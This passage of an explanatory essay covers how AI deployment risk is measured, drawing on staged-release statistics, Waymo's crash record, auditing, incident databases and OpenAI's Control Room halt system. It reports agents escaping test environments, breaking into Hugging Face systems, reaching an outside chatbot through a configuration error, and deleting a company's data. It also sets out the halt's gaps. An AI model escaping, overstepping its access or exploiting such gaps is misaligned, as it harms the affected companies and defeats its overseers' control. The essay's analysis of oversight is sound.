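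Expanding use in smaller steps limits the damage. By the same rule, a stage k times as large as the last one without failures should produce at most about 3 × k failures on average. Going from one million sessions to ten million risks about 30 deletions rather than 3,000. If the rate is that high, the first deletion will probably occur within the first million sessions of the new stage, and the company can stop there. If all ten million sessions pass without a deletion, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 3 in ten million, and the next tenfold step again risks about 30. The company can go from one million sessions to a billion in three such steps.

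Stopping at the first failure will often block a system that is safe enough. Suppose the company accepts at most one failure per million sessions. Each rule in the table gives a system with exactly that failure rate a 5% chance of passing, but they treat a system that is ten times safer very differently:

| Sessions in the stage | Failures allowed | Chance that a system with 1 failure per million passes | Chance that a system with 1 failure per 10 million passes |
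|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 million | 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 4.7 million | 1 | 5% | 92% |
| 6.3 million | 2 | 5% | 97% |

The last rule rarely blocks the safer system, but it stops the release of an unsafe one only after three failures. That many failures may be acceptable if they delete files, but not if they kill people.

The company also has to follow its rule. If it repeats a failed stage without changing anything, an unsafe system gets another 5% chance of passing each time, and its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 40%.

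Official guidance is less exact. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) advises public bodies to reassess risks after early trial releases and to keep monitoring a live service. Teams score the likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 covers every probability under 5%. The score depends heavily on how much use the team considers. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use scores 1 if the team considers a single use, but over three million uses the chance of at least one failure is 95%, which scores 5.

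### What the early stages miss

Limited release can find problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some of the company's staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. In one case, according to IT Brief New Zealand, the model found many stuck processes on a computer and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it could run. OpenAI later restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. Outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate without knowing the number of sessions in those weeks.

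The first users may also differ from later ones. Suppose an agent gives dangerous advice to one person in 20,000 because of how they describe a rare illness. A first stage with 10,000 people has a 61% chance of including none of these people, however many sessions each person starts. A billion users would include 50,000 of them. An AI company's employees are a particularly poor sample because they are mostly healthy adults who know a lot about AI.

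Slow harms can also go undetected during a staged rollout. If doctors take three months to lose a skill, a two-week stage will end before anyone can detect the loss. Some harms, like the one in Critch and Russell's story about the stress chatbot, appear only when many people in the same group use a system.

A developer can reduce the first two problems by choosing early users at random from everyone who will eventually get the system, then following them for months and comparing them with people still on the waiting list. This has to happen early, while people are still willing to go without the system. METR struggled to find programmers who would work without AI once they were used to having it.

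### Counting crashes per mile

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This figure comes from the rule of three: 3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000). A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

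*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the human rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, so the distance without a death would now be between 215 and 275 million miles.

A test fleet could hardly manage that, but a taxi service can. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes the number of crashes avoided and the percentage reduction compared with human drivers, from which the approximate counts below follow:

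| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so chance may have made Waymo look safer than it is. But the plausible range goes up to only about nine, which would still be 85% fewer than expected. Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison, because at a rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than four over the same distance.

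To calculate the human crash rates, Waymo used police records and mileage estimates from the same cities, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate of injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

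Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator and listed them so that others can check. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an independent analysis by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. That measure includes many minor collisions, so it doesn't contradict the larger reduction in injuries. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, also compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. They found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were almost as large against human drivers in the newest cars.

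The comparison has limits. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. The results therefore don't show how the cars would do on an icy country road. Empty cars also make the record look better, because they have nobody inside to hurt. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with no passengers. Jang found that empty cars explained about 42% of the gap between automated cars and human drivers in the share of fairly serious crashes that injured someone. Empty trips also affect the total, because a taxi drives extra miles between customers that a private car would not.

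These objections are more about how large the benefit is than whether it exists. They also don't apply equally to other companies, few of which publish their mileage.

### When the lights went out

The growth that gave Waymo its evidence also exposed a new kind of failure. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service.

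Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many sent requests at the same time that staff could not keep up. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and said it would adapt them to the service's current size.

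Suppose a company's remote staff can answer 20 requests for help a minute from its cars and normally receive five. A power cut raises that to 30, so the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the next will wait 15 minutes, even though no individual car has changed. A company that relies on human help as a fallback needs enough staff for when every car needs help at once, and it can't estimate that number from ordinary days.

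Crash statistics miss this failure altogether, because they count collisions. A stationary car can delay a fire engine without touching anyone.

### Who can see what

Chatbots have no equivalent of a crash report that the law requires for every collision. Researchers rely on several kinds of evidence, each of which leaves something out:

| Method | Who holds the data | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
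| Privacy-preserving analysis of conversations | The developer | What people did after the conversation |
| Tests built from real use | The developer | Very rare failures and new kinds of use |
| Incident databases | The public | Unreported failures and the number of uses |
| Independent audits | The developer, which gives the auditor some access | Anything outside the agreed access and criteria |
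| User surveys | Whoever runs the survey | Harm that users haven't noticed |

Analysing conversations covers more use than other methods, and software can group and summarise them without researchers reading individual messages. But careful checking takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring OpenAI's strongest models takes about 20% as much as running them. That gives a company a reason to examine only a sample. If it examines a random 1% of a billion conversations, and 100 of the billion go badly wrong, it has a 37% chance of seeing none of them.

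Surveys can capture what happened after a conversation. They work poorly when people misjudge how AI affected them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did when they wrongly thought it had made them faster. An AI developer could combine the methods by asking a random group of users for permission to link their conversations to later surveys or health records. This would be slow, and the users who agree may differ from those who don't, but it could connect bad answers to actual harm.

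*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares what different auditors can see. Outside auditors are more independent than a company's own teams but can see less. The company's teams can examine a model's training and internal workings. Regulators and trusted outside firms may see some documents or logs, while most academics and campaigners can only send questions to the finished product and study the answers.

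The paper also adopts six monitoring categories from a 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They cover whether a system still does its job, the reliability of the software around it, how people use it, safety and security, compliance with the law, and effects on society. Testing the model alone would not detect OpenAI's July network fault, which would belong in the second category, or doctors' loss of skill, which would belong in the third.

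Auditors who have access to a system must still decide what to measure. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for both groups. An auditing tool later confirmed both claims from the same data, which was possible because the two sides defined fairness differently.

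Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors first turn a requirement into something measurable, then keep estimating the risk that the system violates it, and intervene when that risk exceeds a limit. This would extend the logic of a staged release throughout a product's life. The proposal is more advanced for fairness, where some laws already specify a number, than for safety, where researchers often haven't agreed on what counts as a failure.

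Companies can also keep evidence from the authorities. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions and by early September had received only a partial answer, according to The Next Web (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it is unclear whether the requirement covers this incident, because OpenAI says it never put the main model involved on the market.

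### Why incident counts rise

Public incident databases don't depend on companies' permission, but their totals are easy to misread. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026, TIME) reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Reports of malicious use grew most, to eight times their 2022 level, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

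A count of reported incidents is the product of three numbers:

reported incidents = number of uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

If use triples while the risk per use halves, and people report the same share of incidents as before, the number of reported incidents rises by 50%. It would also rise by 50% if use and risk stayed the same but journalists covered 50% more incidents.

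The share of incidents that get reported has almost certainly changed. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny, and that the reports cover only a fraction of the harm people experience. In more than a third of incidents since 2023, nobody identified the AI's developer, so those incidents cannot be included in any company's rate of incidents per use.

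Road safety researchers also can't calculate incident rates when they lack mileage. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* notes that Waymo and Cruise reported more incidents than other companies, as expected given their larger fleets. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from test environments, according to a related item in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Calculating a rate from that count would require the number of agent runs.

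Developers could supply such figures by publishing the failures they find and how many conversations or agent actions they handle for each type of use.

### Limiting the damage

Monitoring can catch a failure only after it begins, so the remaining harm depends on what the failure can affect and how quickly someone can reverse it. The easiest protection is to withhold access the task doesn't require. The agent that destroyed PocketOS's data could not have done so if its token had only allowed it to manage web addresses.

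Companies can also add checks before irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of agents' actions, about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If an agent asked permission only for those, its user would see about eight requests per 1,000 actions and might read them. The agent would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, which is harder for a database command than for an email. OpenAI normally requires employees who use its programming agent to run an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Vadlamani and colleagues cite a forum in which members of the public strongly supported requiring agents to get explicit consent before handling sensitive data in fields such as health and finance.

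A fallback procedure lets work continue when the system stops. A clinic, for example, might keep paper forms and have staff practise using them. Rollback restores an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it can't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed. The British toolkit calls a clear response plan an important but often overlooked option, since a quick response can greatly reduce the impact of a failure.

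### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) presents a central system that tracks all the work the company's models do for research and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model at work. When they or the staff decide to stop a job, Control Room marks it as terminated, and the computers running the model refuse its next request. The delay comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse requests by default.

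That default suits research, where an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time, but it would be dangerous in a hospital with no fallback. OpenAI's public services use a separate arrangement, so the 35-second figure doesn't necessarily apply to ChatGPT.

The figure also excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September 2026, a research agent exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 it took two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster switch would have saved little of that time. OpenAI has since made the halt automatic when its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet. This should help much more than a faster switch, provided that the monitors detect the access.

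Even a 35-second halt can be too slow, since the PocketOS agent deleted the company's data in nine seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and if each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions before the halt was complete. A program that an agent has already started might also keep running after the model stops writing, because Control Room blocks the model's next request but doesn't stop the program.

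OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the system as one of several layers of protection, including restricted networks and safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to the public. OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break out of the restricted environments but, EconoTimes notes, does not claim that a breach is impossible. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured, evidence-based arguments that training is safe, but acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

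The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself and covers one part of the response. A stronger test would have outsiders plant harmful behaviour without telling staff when, then measure the time from the first bad action until everything the agent started has stopped. Even if 100 such drills all succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as about 3% per emergency, and real emergencies may differ from the drills.
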